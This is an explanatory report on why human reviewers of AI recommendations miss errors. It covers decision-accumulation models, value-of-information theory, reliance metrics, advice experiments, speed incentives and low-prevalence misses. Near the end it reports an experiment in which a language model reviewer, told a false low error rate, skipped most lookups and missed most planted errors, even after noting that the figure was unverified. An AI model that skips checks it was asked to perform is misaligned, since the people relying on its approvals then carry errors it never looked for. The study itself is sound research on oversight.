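An approval can become useless when missed errors are worse for the people relying on it than the reviewer assumed. Suppose a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad spends five seconds on each recommendation and passes only the verdict to a hospital. For the hospital, missing an error is 20 times worse than overriding a correct recommendation, so it should override any recommendation with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong. Approved recommendations are wrong 4.97% of the time, so the hospital should override every recommendation, whatever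 the verdict. If the reviewer also reported how likely they thought each recommendation was to be wrong, the hospital could cut its expected loss by 37%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define a measure that fits this comparison. They measure what a signal adds to a set of decisions by how much it raises the best average payoff anyone could get from those decisions alone. They reason that information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions, so a signal that adds a lot is one the decisions do not already reflect. For the hospital, the reviewer's doubts add a lot and the verdicts add nothing.

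*EduPanel* (2026) shows the same gap between noticing and deciding in experts. They rated teaching videos and then checked an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, yet they rarely revised their own ratings. Keeping one's own rating is the right response to a bad suggestion, but a record of final ratings doesn't show whether the expert noticed the error. The researchers could tell only because they also asked the experts how much they agreed with the AI. Reviewers could supply the same information by rating their doubt, which would take a second or two.

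### Quick answers follow the initial leaning

In the tables, the reviewer answers when the window closes. A reviewer who may answer earlier faces a related problem, which Linn and Lawley (2024), in *Hitting Probabilities for Fast Stochastic Search*, work out for the drift diffusion model. The reviewer has thresholds at +z and −z and starts at a point s on the approval side, so approval is closer. Consider only the decisions that finish within a time T. For small T, the share that go against the initial leaning is approximately

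[(z − s)/(z + s)] × exp(−2Az/c²) × exp(−2zs/(c²T))

Here the drift rate A is positive if the evidence favours the leaning and negative if it opposes it. T appears only in the last factor, which falls to zero as T shrinks. Almost all sufficiently quick decisions will therefore agree with the leaning, however strong the evidence against it. In so short a time, the total can reach a threshold only through an unusual run of noise, which is far more likely to carry it to the nearer one.

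If the invented reviewer has thresholds at 4, starts at 1, and sees only wrong recommendations, they would override 79% of them with no time limit. Among decisions that take less than four seconds of weighing evidence, they would override 40%, falling to 8% for those under two seconds and 0.2% for those under one.

The theorem applies only to a reviewer whose thresholds stay fixed and who doesn't know about the deadline. It therefore explains why the quickest approvals in a log deserve the least trust, but not what people do when they are about to run out of time. Very quick decisions are also rare. The invented reviewer finishes about a tenth of these cases within four seconds and roughly one in 800 within one second.

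A reviewer who knows about the deadline may lower their thresholds, which makes the problem worse. If this reviewer lowered the approval threshold from 4 to 1, they would start the case already at the threshold and approve without weighing any evidence.

A reliable AI can have that effect even without a deadline. A reviewer with a threshold of 4 stops checking once the odds reach about 7 to 1, or 88% confidence. But an AI that is right 95% of the time starts the reviewer at 19 to 1, or 5.9 on the same scale, so someone content to be 88% sure has no reason to begin. With such an AI, the reviewer in the earlier example, who looked up citations until the odds reached 19 to 1, would approve the report without checking any.

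Adding reviewers doesn't help if the first answer decides the outcome. Linn and Lawley cite earlier work showing that the first member of a large group to decide tends to be the one who started with the strongest leaning.

### Why a little checking can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate and extend the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The theorem requires the chance of each possible observation to change smoothly as the amount of information available to a decision-maker increases from zero. It also requires that, when this amount is near zero, the best choice stays close to what it would be with no information, whatever the person observes. The value of information then has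 a slope of zero at the start. If larger amounts of information are worth something, the value must at some point rise faster than in proportion to the amount.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that when there are only a few possible actions, each is the best one for a range of beliefs. If a person's belief is well inside one of these ranges, information that barely moves it can't change what they do. A reviewer who considers wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting equally bad should approve whenever the chance of error is below 50%, and their initial estimate for this AI is 5%.

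Evidence that accumulates over time, as in the drift diffusion model, doesn't meet the smoothness condition if one measures information by time, but the conclusion still holds. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) finds that, with two possible states of the world, the marginal value of this kind of evidence starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls.

The invented reviewer shows the same pattern. The net benefit of review is the number of errors caught minus the number of correct recommendations overridden, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Over 1,000 recommendations, the first ten seconds per case reduce mistakes by 2.5 in total, the next ten by another 10.4, the third ten by 10.1, and the fourth ten by 7.7.

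Spreading review time thinly is therefore a bad policy. Suppose the reviewer has 5,000 seconds for those 1,000 recommendations. Spending five seconds on each would prevent about 0.1 mistakes on balance. If the reviewer instead spent thirty seconds on each of 167 chosen at random and approved the rest unread, that would prevent nearly four. Radner and Stiglitz drew similar conclusions about markets, arguing that people won't buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it.

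Economists have raised several objections to treating the theorem as a general law. One is that it fails when the decision-maker starts out undecided, because even a slight change of belief then changes the choice. The reviewer for whom a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless override starts out nearly undecided. They should override above a 4.8% chance of error and they start at 5%, so even a two-second review cuts the expected loss by 18%.

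Chade and Schlee also give examples in which a small amount of information brings a small chance of certainty. A misplaced decimal point works this way, because a reviewer who sees it knows the AI made an error. If a tenth of the AI's errors were obvious to anyone within two seconds, a two-second review would catch 10% of errors instead of almost none, and errors among approvals would fall from 5% to about 4.5%. The equal-cost table therefore understates the value of very short reviews wherever the AI makes blatant mistakes. It should become more accurate as developers remove those mistakes.

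A deeper objection is that the value of a small amount of information depends on what counts as a small amount. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves a person's beliefs on average, and assumes the person gets the most useful information of each amount. Even a tiny amount then has positive marginal value whenever the person has a real choice to make. If the person instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the marginal value of the first small amount is almost always zero.

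Reviewers are somewhere between these extremes. Someone who reads a report from the top takes whatever evidence comes, while someone who goes straight to the figure on which the conclusion depends is choosing evidence well. However, Chade and Schlee show that if even the first unit of information costs something, as a reviewer's time always does, no change of units can make it worthwhile to buy only a small amount, as a short review does.

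*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the stakes. The condition depends only on the information, not on the decision-maker's preferences. If it fails, the first small amount is worth having for at least one set of stakes.

### Measuring reliance without blaming the clock

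Researchers often say that people rely on AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. By that standard, the reviewer who has five seconds and treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally bad relies too much on the AI in more than 99% of the cases where it errs. Yet no other way of using the same evidence would lead to fewer mistakes. The standard judges each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, which the reviewer couldn't know at the time.

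*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews the recent literature and finds three common ways of conceptualising reliance, with clear gaps in how researchers measure it. The most developed alternative is *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when their own differs. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same material.

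Part of the shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Guo and colleagues measure it by making the ideal decision-maker follow the AI exactly as often as the person did and seeing how much performance drops. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping participants recognise the AI's mistakes could therefore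 have improved their performance far more than telling them to trust it less, which would have made almost no difference.

The method has a weakness when applied to rushed reviewers, because its ideal decision-maker has no time limit. A reviewer who approves everything because five seconds is too short would show a large reliance loss and no discrimination loss, as though they trusted the AI too much. A fairer benchmark would be the best anyone could do with the evidence a person can gather in the review window. The model calculations above use this benchmark for an invented reviewer, but applying it to real reviewers would require their time-accuracy curves.

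The method also requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already agreed with the AI's advice. In everyday review, there is often no initial decision to compare, because the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a view.

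## How does seeing the AI's answer change the way a reviewer weighs evidence?

So far, the invented reviewer has used only one fact about the AI, how often it is right. But seeing a recommendation first can also change how a person reads the case. Psychologists study this by comparing people's answers and response times with and without advice. They then work out which part of a sequential-sampling model must change to reproduce the difference.

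### Starting point, rate or threshold

The AI's answer could shift the reviewer's starting point, so that they begin closer to approval and then weigh the case as usual. It could change the rate at which evidence builds up, so that each second of reading adds a little extra support for the recommended answer. Or it could change the threshold, so that the reviewer needs more or less evidence before answering.

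Suppose the reviewer must answer after weighing evidence for T seconds and the recommendation is wrong. The case pushes the total towards overriding at speed A, while the advice gives approval a head start of s and an extra rate of b. Then

catch rate = Φ((A − b)√T/c − s/(c√T))

As the reviewer reads for longer, the head start matters less and the extra rate matters more. The table shows both effects for the invented reviewer without a ceiling, with s = 1 or b = 0.1.

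| Review time (illustrative) | Catch rate if advice has no effect | With a head start | With an extra rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60% | 23% | 56% |
| 5 seconds | 69% | 50% | 62% |
| 10 seconds | 77% | 66% | 67% |
| 30 seconds | 91% | 88% | 79% |

In a two-second review, the reviewer's head start toward the AI's answer causes them to miss most errors, and the extra rate at which they accumulate evidence for that answer hardly matters. At thirty seconds, the extra rate causes more missed errors. Neither changes the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), because both also make the reviewer less likely to override correct answers.

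With a head start, the reviewer counts the recommendation as evidence once, whereas with an extra rate, the reviewer counts it again every second. Repeated counting can make sense when cases vary in difficulty, though it seems irrational, because if a reviewer is still undecided after a long look, the evidence is probably weak and the advice deserves more weight.

Thresholds matter only when the reviewer can answer before the clock forces a decision. If advice made the invented reviewer more cautious and raised both thresholds from 4 to 5, the share of reviews finished within ten seconds would fall from 47% to 30%. Lowering only the approval threshold works much like giving approval a head start. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains that models with a separate total for each answer represent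 a bias towards one answer as unequal thresholds, while the diffusion model represents it as a shifted starting point. Two studies can therefore describe the same behaviour in different terms.

A head start does much more harm when reviewers hurry by lowering both thresholds. A head start of 1 cuts the invented reviewer's catch rate from 88% to 79% with thresholds at 4, and from 73% to 46% with thresholds at 2. The extra rate lowers the catch rate by 11 points with thresholds at 4 and by 8 points with thresholds at 2. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, which concerns choices between selfish and generous options, reports simulations with the same pattern, in which narrower thresholds make people's choices more extreme when they start out leaning one way.

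Experimenters can look for a head start by comparing fast answers with slow ones. In *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, Dekel and Sagi (2020) asked seven people which way a briefly flashed pattern was tilted, and made one tilt either common or rare. Among the faster half of answers, people were about 30 percentage points more likely to report that tilt when it was common. Among the slower half, its frequency made no difference, although people told the tilts apart about equally well in both halves. A diffusion model with a head start closely reproduced these results, and the effect appeared again in 50 people tested online.

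Bias doesn't always work this way. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, people looked for targets under conditions that made them more or less willing to report one. A change in the rate at which they accumulated evidence explained their answers better than a change in their starting point. Neither experiment involved advice, so they identify two effects to look for but don't establish whether a recommendation produces either.

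### Advice in simulated air traffic control

The most detailed work on advice uses a simplified air traffic control task. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people saw pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on crossing paths. They had eight seconds to decide whether the two would pass within five nautical miles of each other. Each person completed 2,400 trials. In half of them, a label beside the aircraft gave an automated aid's answer, which was right 90% of the time. In the other half, a row of hash signs appeared instead.

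Each trial on which the aid was wrong had an unaided counterpart with the same aircraft speeds and distances, at the same position in the sequence. This let the researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case.

| Situation | Accuracy | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Matched trials without the aid | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
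| Aid was wrong | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Matched trials without the aid | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

If each disagreement with the aid counts as an override, participants caught 73% of the aid's errors and wrongly overrode 6% of its correct answers. They were right about 92% of the time with the aid and 89% without it, while the aid alone was right 90% of the time.

Seeing the advice made people more accurate, but it also made their agreement weaker evidence that the aid was right. By the formula for errors among approvals, about 3.1% of the recommendations they agreed with were wrong. If they had answered without seeing the aid, only about 1.4% of the recommendations that matched their answers would have been wrong.

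### Excitation and inhibition

Strickland and colleagues used the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. In this model, advice can speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) and slow down the total for the other answer (inhibition). They estimated excitation as the rate at which evidence built up for the recommended answer minus the rate for the same answer on comparable unaided trials. They measured inhibition as how far the rate for the opposite answer fell below its unaided level.

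A made-up race without random variation shows why the distinction between excitation and inhibition matters. Both totals start at zero, and the reviewer acts on whichever reaches 80 points first. When a recommendation is wrong, the override total gains 8 points a second and the approval total gains 5, so the reviewer overrides after ten seconds. Excitation of 4 points a second would raise the approval total's speed to 9, and the reviewer would wrongly approve after about nine seconds. Inhibition of 1.5 points a second would slow the override total to 6.5, so the reviewer would still override, but after about 12.3 seconds.

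Excitation can also produce an approval without any evidence from the case. At 4 points a second, the advice alone would bring the approval total to 80 in 20 seconds. Inhibition only slows the other total, so a reviewer influenced purely by inhibition has to get some evidence from the case before approving.

In the aircraft experiment, inhibition was a much larger effect than excitation. The estimates of inhibition were roughly 10 to 13 times their standard deviation, while those of excitation were only two to three times theirs. Thresholds hardly changed. The response times also support this pattern, since people took longer to contradict wrong advice but were no faster when they agreed with right advice. A head start towards the recommended answer should have made those agreements faster. The researchers also fitted a version of the model in which people read the label first and started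 a step closer to its answer, but found no support for it.

The researchers suggest that inhibition let participants benefit from the aid without handing the decision over to it. That is plausible, but participants still followed 27% of the wrong advice, and they would have made errors on only 11% of the same cases unaided. In simulations with the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of these extra errors, as well as most of the benefit when the aid was right. The people who gained most from right advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

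Participants also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. The bonus scheme made accepting wrong advice nine times as costly as rejecting right advice. Participants weren't told the exact ratio, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice was much worse. And the aid was no better at the task than they were.

### What changes when the aid is more reliable

A follow-up experiment, *Automated decision aids* (2023), used the same kind of aircraft task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Compared with unaided work, both aids raised accuracy when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. When participants correctly contradicted wrong advice, they again took longer than on matched unaided trials. The 75% aid affected answers and response times less than the 95% aid did, and participants trusted it less.

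Participants also seemed to use the two aids differently. They mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser. In the model, advice from the 95% aid itself added evidence for the recommended answer, which is called excitation. People who trusted the aid more tended to show more excitation. Across these experiments, Strickland, Boag and colleagues report that people rely mostly on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start to add excitation when it is better.

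This is worrying for reviewers of good AI systems. The earlier calculations showed that a reviewer needs more evidence to justify overriding a reliable AI. These experiments suggest that a reliable aid's advice can also become some of the reviewer's evidence for approving it. Relying on the advice is rational up to a point, but an approval based largely on it adds little information beyond the advice itself.

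Being busy doesn't necessarily make people rely on advice more directly. In data that Strickland, Boag and colleagues reanalysed, participants used an aid to judge whether aircraft would conflict, and sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs that required a different response. Inhibition was present with and without the extra task. Excitation was weaker with the extra task, and the evidence favoured a difference by about 15 to 1, but there wasn't enough evidence to show that excitation was present in either condition. Excitation may have been weaker because it would have led participants to answer the conflict question before they noticed the call sign.

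### A deadline should cut off overrides first

If contradicting the AI takes longer than agreeing with it, a shorter review window should prevent more overrides than approvals. This is an inference from the response times, and the aircraft experiments didn't test it. The eight-second limit in the 2021 study was generous, and participants failed to answer within it only 0.17% of the time.

In the made-up race, inhibition of 1.5 points slows a correct override by 23%, the same slowdown as in the 2021 experiment. Suppose the approval total gains 8 points a second when the recommendation is correct, so approval takes ten seconds. With a 12-second window, the reviewer approves every correct recommendation in time but overrides none of the wrong ones before the window closes.

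If the AI acts unless someone stops it, an override that comes too late has the same result as an approval, even though the reviewer was about to object. The log would then contain no decision, or perhaps a record of consent.

In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, a review of this kind of modelling in realistic tasks, Boag, Strickland and colleagues also warn that under high time pressure, responses slowed by inhibition "may become unacceptably slow". In the closest test they describe, the delay had a different cause. People who had to watch for particular aircraft while judging conflicts raised their thresholds for the conflict judgement, and they failed to answer in time far more often when deadlines were tighter.

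Reviewers can adapt, however, by lowering their thresholds, as people did in every study in the review that increased time pressure. Lowering the threshold in the made-up race from 80 to 60 would bring the override forward to 9.2 seconds, well inside the window, but any lower threshold also leads to more mistakes. Time pressure can also push people towards the safer answer. Boag and colleagues report that air traffic controllers in a hurry become readier to declare a conflict, which would lead to more overrides when an aid reports no conflict.

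### Advice about X-rays

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, studied a task closer to ordinary approval. They showed 46 people recruited online X-rays of limbs with a one-line verdict above each, such as "AI: Fractured", and asked them to agree or disagree. The verdicts, which were right about two-thirds of the time, supposedly came from an AI in one half of the experiment and from other participants in the other half. Messages at unpredictable moments urged people to answer faster.

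Participants rejected 74% of the wrong verdicts (the catch rate) and 18% of the right ones (the false override rate). They agreed equally often with the AI and with people, but took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice came from the AI. In a linear ballistic accumulator model, the delay came from a higher threshold for AI advice, meaning participants needed more evidence before responding, while evidence accumulated at the same rate. On this account, people were a little more cautious with the AI but read the X-rays just as well.

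In a second experiment, with another 46 people, the human advice supposedly came from trained radiologists. Again, responses to AI advice were slower, by 47 milliseconds, and rates were almost identical, but the evidence for higher thresholds was weaker. In one of the four comparisons, where people disagreed with correct advice, the estimate leaned towards a lower threshold for the AI.

Van Maanen and colleagues estimate that a general leaning towards agreement had 5 to 30 times the effect of the AI label. The size of that leaning is hard to measure, because their preferred models let the thresholds differ between right and wrong advice. In the first experiment, the estimated amount of evidence people needed to agree was much lower for wrong human advice than for right advice (2.6 against 3.5 on the model's scale), but people couldn't have known whether the advice was right before weighing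 the evidence. Some of the apparent threshold effect in the X-ray study may therefore reflect the X-rays themselves. Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by not letting thresholds depend on the right answer.

### Why the studies disagree, and how to settle it

The equal rates found for X-rays are compatible with the inhibition found for aircraft. Strickland and colleagues measured the effect of advice compared with none. Van Maanen and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice and had no unaided trials, so their result concerns the effect of the label "AI". If both kinds of advice slowed the opposite answer by the same amount, their comparison would show no difference in rates.

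*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, is the only one of these advice experiments to vary time pressure. In it, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from a human or an AI that was right 60% or 80% of the time. In the diffusion model, advice mainly affected the starting point, which is how far people lean towards an answer before they weigh the evidence. They leaned more towards agreeing when the advice was better and when they were under time pressure. When people had enough time, they leaned against the weaker AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it didn't make them rely more on the better AI.

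Of the three mechanisms, a head start that grows under time pressure is the most dangerous for short reviews, so this result would matter if it held up. So far it comes from one student project that used an artificial task and a small sample split between two kinds of adviser. Boag and colleagues report a comparable finding for medical images, where a cue that was right 65% of the time shifted people's bias towards the diagnosis it suggested.

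The choice of model also limits what a study can find. The diffusion model combines evidence into a single total, so it can't distinguish inhibition from excitation. Van Rossum's analysis therefore couldn't have found the pattern in the aircraft data.

The wording of the answer buttons may also matter. In the aircraft task, people answered "conflict" or "no conflict", so they couldn't lean towards the aid's answer until they had read it. With "agree" and "disagree" buttons, as in the X-ray task, people can lean towards agreeing before the case appears. Most approval screens have buttons of this kind. None of these studies tested whether the buttons have this effect, but if they do, real reviewers may be more likely to start out leaning towards the AI's answer than the aircraft results suggest.

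The studies also differed in their incentives and in how reliable the advice was. The aircraft participants faced a heavy penalty for accepting wrong advice, which gave them a reason to examine each case. The X-ray participants received a standard payment and reminders to hurry. The follow-up aircraft experiment found that advice works differently at 75% and 95% reliability, so results with advice that is right 60% or 65% of the time may not apply to an AI that rarely errs.

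An experimenter could settle the question by giving the same people matched cases with and without advice, imposing several deadlines, and comparing the two kinds of button. If wrong advice does the most harm at the shortest deadline and the harm fades with time, advice works mainly through a head start. If the harm grows with time, advice works through the rate at which evidence builds up. If people mostly run out of time whether the advice is right or wrong, they have raised their thresholds. Some deadlines should be longer than ten seconds, because decisions in the realistic tasks that Boag and colleagues reviewed took about two to ten seconds on average. In longer reviews, people may read, search and compare in separate stages, so a model with one continuous build-up of evidence may no longer fit.

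## Why do reviewers often stop checking before their time runs out?

A review window sets only the maximum review time, because reviewers can stop early. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In one condition, people earned a bonus for a right answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds without a limit, and made worse use of the advice. Haduong and Smith attribute the result to rushing. Part of the drop in average time may have occurred because the limit discouraged a few very long decisions that would have raised the average. Participants also received a fixed base payment for the whole task, so finishing early raised their hourly earnings.

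### Speed can pay better than accuracy

Psychologists call the number of correct decisions per unit of time the reward rate. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* gives a formula for it, which in this report's terms is

reward rate = accuracy / (review time + gap between cases + error rate × time lost per error)

The table applies it to the invented reviewer, who sees right and wrong recommendations equally often and stops when the evidence reaches a threshold.

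| Threshold (illustrative) | Accuracy | Average review time | Right calls per hour, no gap or penalty | With a 30-second gap between cases | With 60 seconds lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guesses) | 50% | 1 second | 1,800 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 73% | 5 seconds | 560 | 76 | 126 |
| 4 | 88% | 13 seconds | 240 | 73 | 156 |
| 6 | 95% | 23 seconds | 151 | 65 | 134 |

If the next case appears at once and errors carry no penalty, the reviewer gets the most decisions right by guessing. A gap between cases makes some checking worthwhile, because rushing no longer gets the reviewer through many more cases. Having to spend a minute on each error raises the best threshold further. In the last two columns, the reward rate rises and then falls as the threshold goes up. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* describes this inverted U.

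A reliable AI makes checking even less attractive. If it is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves every case in one second each makes 57 right calls a minute. Suppose each error then takes up 60 seconds of the reviewer's time. Even a check that caught every error would have to take less than 4.2 seconds per case to produce more right calls per minute than approving everything. At ten minutes per error, the check could take up to 33 seconds. But somebody else often spends those ten minutes, so the reviewer doesn't count them.

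People seem to respond to these incentives, at least in the laboratory. *Of monkeys and men* reviews studies in which participants set thresholds close to those that maximise the reward rate, although some waited longer to be more accurate, particularly when the task was new to them. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger rewards lowered people's thresholds and larger penalties raised them. A reviewer whose employer counts closed cases is rewarded for closing each case but faces little penalty for errors.

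Stopping early can also make sense when the evidence is poor. According to *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, someone who wants the highest reward rate should gather little evidence when the answer is obvious, little or none when there is nothing to find, and a lot only in cases between the two. The hotel reviews may have been close to having nothing to find, because people judging them without help are right only about 55% of the time.

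### When checking isn't worth the effort

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. A worker who puts effort *s* into checking detects an error, if there is one, with probability

1 − exp(−αs)

Here α measures how good the worker is at checking. The worker finds the most errors with the first bit of effort, and each further bit is harder than the last. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves.

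Suppose that one AI output in ten is wrong and that finding an error is worth 10 units to the worker, after subtracting the cost of redoing the task. Finding every error would then be worth 1 unit per case. Let effort cost s + s²/2, one of the forms the paper suggests. The first sliver of effort costs 1 unit for each unit of effort and brings in α, so checking pays only if α is above 1. A worker with α = 0.9 does none. One with α = 1.1 does a little and catches 5% of the errors, and one with α = 2 catches 38%. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

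In this version, checking declines gradually to zero as ability falls. The basic model leaves out any fixed effort needed to start a check, such as opening the original record. If that effort is included, checking stops abruptly. Suppose it is 0.11 units. The worker with α = 2 still finds checking just worthwhile and catches 38% of errors. A worker with α = 1.9 catches none, because the benefit of the whole check would be slightly less than the effort it takes. Reading less wouldn't help, because starting would take the same effort.

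Huang and colleagues themselves find sudden changes in a larger choice, whether to hand the task to the AI at all. Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time by hand, which takes 2 units of effort, and loses 20 units when a task fails instead of succeeding. This worker is bad at checking (α = 0.25). If the AI is right 79% of the time, using it would save 2 units of effort but lose an average of 2.2 units through extra failures, so the worker does everything by hand. If the AI improves to 81%, the average loss from extra failures falls to 1.8 units, so the worker hands everything over and checks nothing. The share of tasks that fail then jumps from 10% to 19%.

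That choice makes sense for the worker but is probably bad for the employer, who usually loses more from a failure. The jump happens only when the worker can do the task manually instead. A reviewer who can only approve or override recommendations doesn't have that option, so if they suddenly stop checking, the more likely cause is the fixed effort of starting a check.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate their model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. The clinician took 173 seconds per case alone and 117 with the AI. They matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases alone and 39% with the AI, while the AI's own output matched in 37%. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending most of the 117 seconds checking. The model also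 predicts that a clinician with these abilities would choose to work without the AI. With one clinician and 38 cases, this illustrates the method but doesn't test the theory.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

The fewer errors a reviewer expects, the less checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses somebody 600 minutes. The best policy is then to check each draft for 8.9 minutes if 5% of drafts contain an error, 4.3 minutes if 2% do, and not at all below 0.85%. A reviewer should stop after these times even with an hour available for each draft.

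Under this policy, as long as checking is worthwhile, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, however good the AI is. Improving the AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

Trusting the AI too much takes more time than it saves. In this example, if more than 8.5% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, they save about 12 minutes per draft. But the extra errors take longer than that to deal with, so the total time, including other people's, rises by 33 minutes.

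Lijo tested the effect of a wrong error rate in an experiment with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking everything saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

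When the stated error rate was true, the model largely followed this arithmetic. It looked nothing up in three-quarters of reviews when the rate was 2%, and checked every line in every review when the rate was 10% or more. Overall, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. Partial checking would have been slightly better at low error rates, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

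Lijo then gave the model 40 drafts, of which 30% were faulty, but told it that only 3% were. In 29 of the 40 reviews, the model didn't look anything up. It missed nine of the 12 faulty drafts, but none when Lijo gave it the true rate. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

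The model was no worse at judging what it saw. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, and it missed only errors it hadn't looked for. Given a 3% error rate, its instructions implied that it shouldn't look. The experiment covers one model that was told the costs explicitly. Lijo notes that it doesn't directly show how people behave, since they rarely have such costs spelled out for them.

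### People miss more when there is little to find

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched displays for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that they missed 7% of targets when one appeared half the time, 16% when one appeared a tenth of the time and 30% when one appeared one time in a hundred. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found the same pattern in a harder search, where people missed 42% of targets that appeared half the time and 60% of those that appeared a tenth of the time.

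Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases and 50 clear ones to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed far more of these cancers in their daily work than in a later session where half the cases were cancers. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

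People can miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner or because they demand more evidence before saying they have found something. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people leaned towards answering "absent" by an extra 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity (d′) didn't reliably change (estimated difference 0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Giving up early should reduce sensitivity, so on average it probably explains fewer of the misses than the shift towards answering "absent".

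The size of that change is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Much of reviewers' tendency to accept the AI's decisions is reasonable, since they should need more evidence to override a decision when errors are rare. The same tendency can be very harmful in cancer screening, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

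Feedback after every case made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that the person was right to answer "absent". Someone who dismisses the same security warning every day without coming to harm gets similar feedback, and so does a programmer who approves a coding agent's harmless commands. Caruso and colleagues studied visual search, so extending their result to warnings and approval prompts is an inference.

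Some misses may also be slips. People who keep answering "absent" can press the button out of habit, and they can catch such mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Lapses of attention may matter even more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and often asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People searching for rare targets missed more of them, but in most of the analyses, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and rarity together. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, because the competing models often performed similarly and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with earlier research on rare targets.

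More time might do little for a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that test cases with known answers can reduce misses of rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the tests featured the same kind of target.

### More time isn't always more checking

A slow review can also be a poor one. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people were less accurate and took slightly longer to answer "absent" correctly when their minds had wandered.

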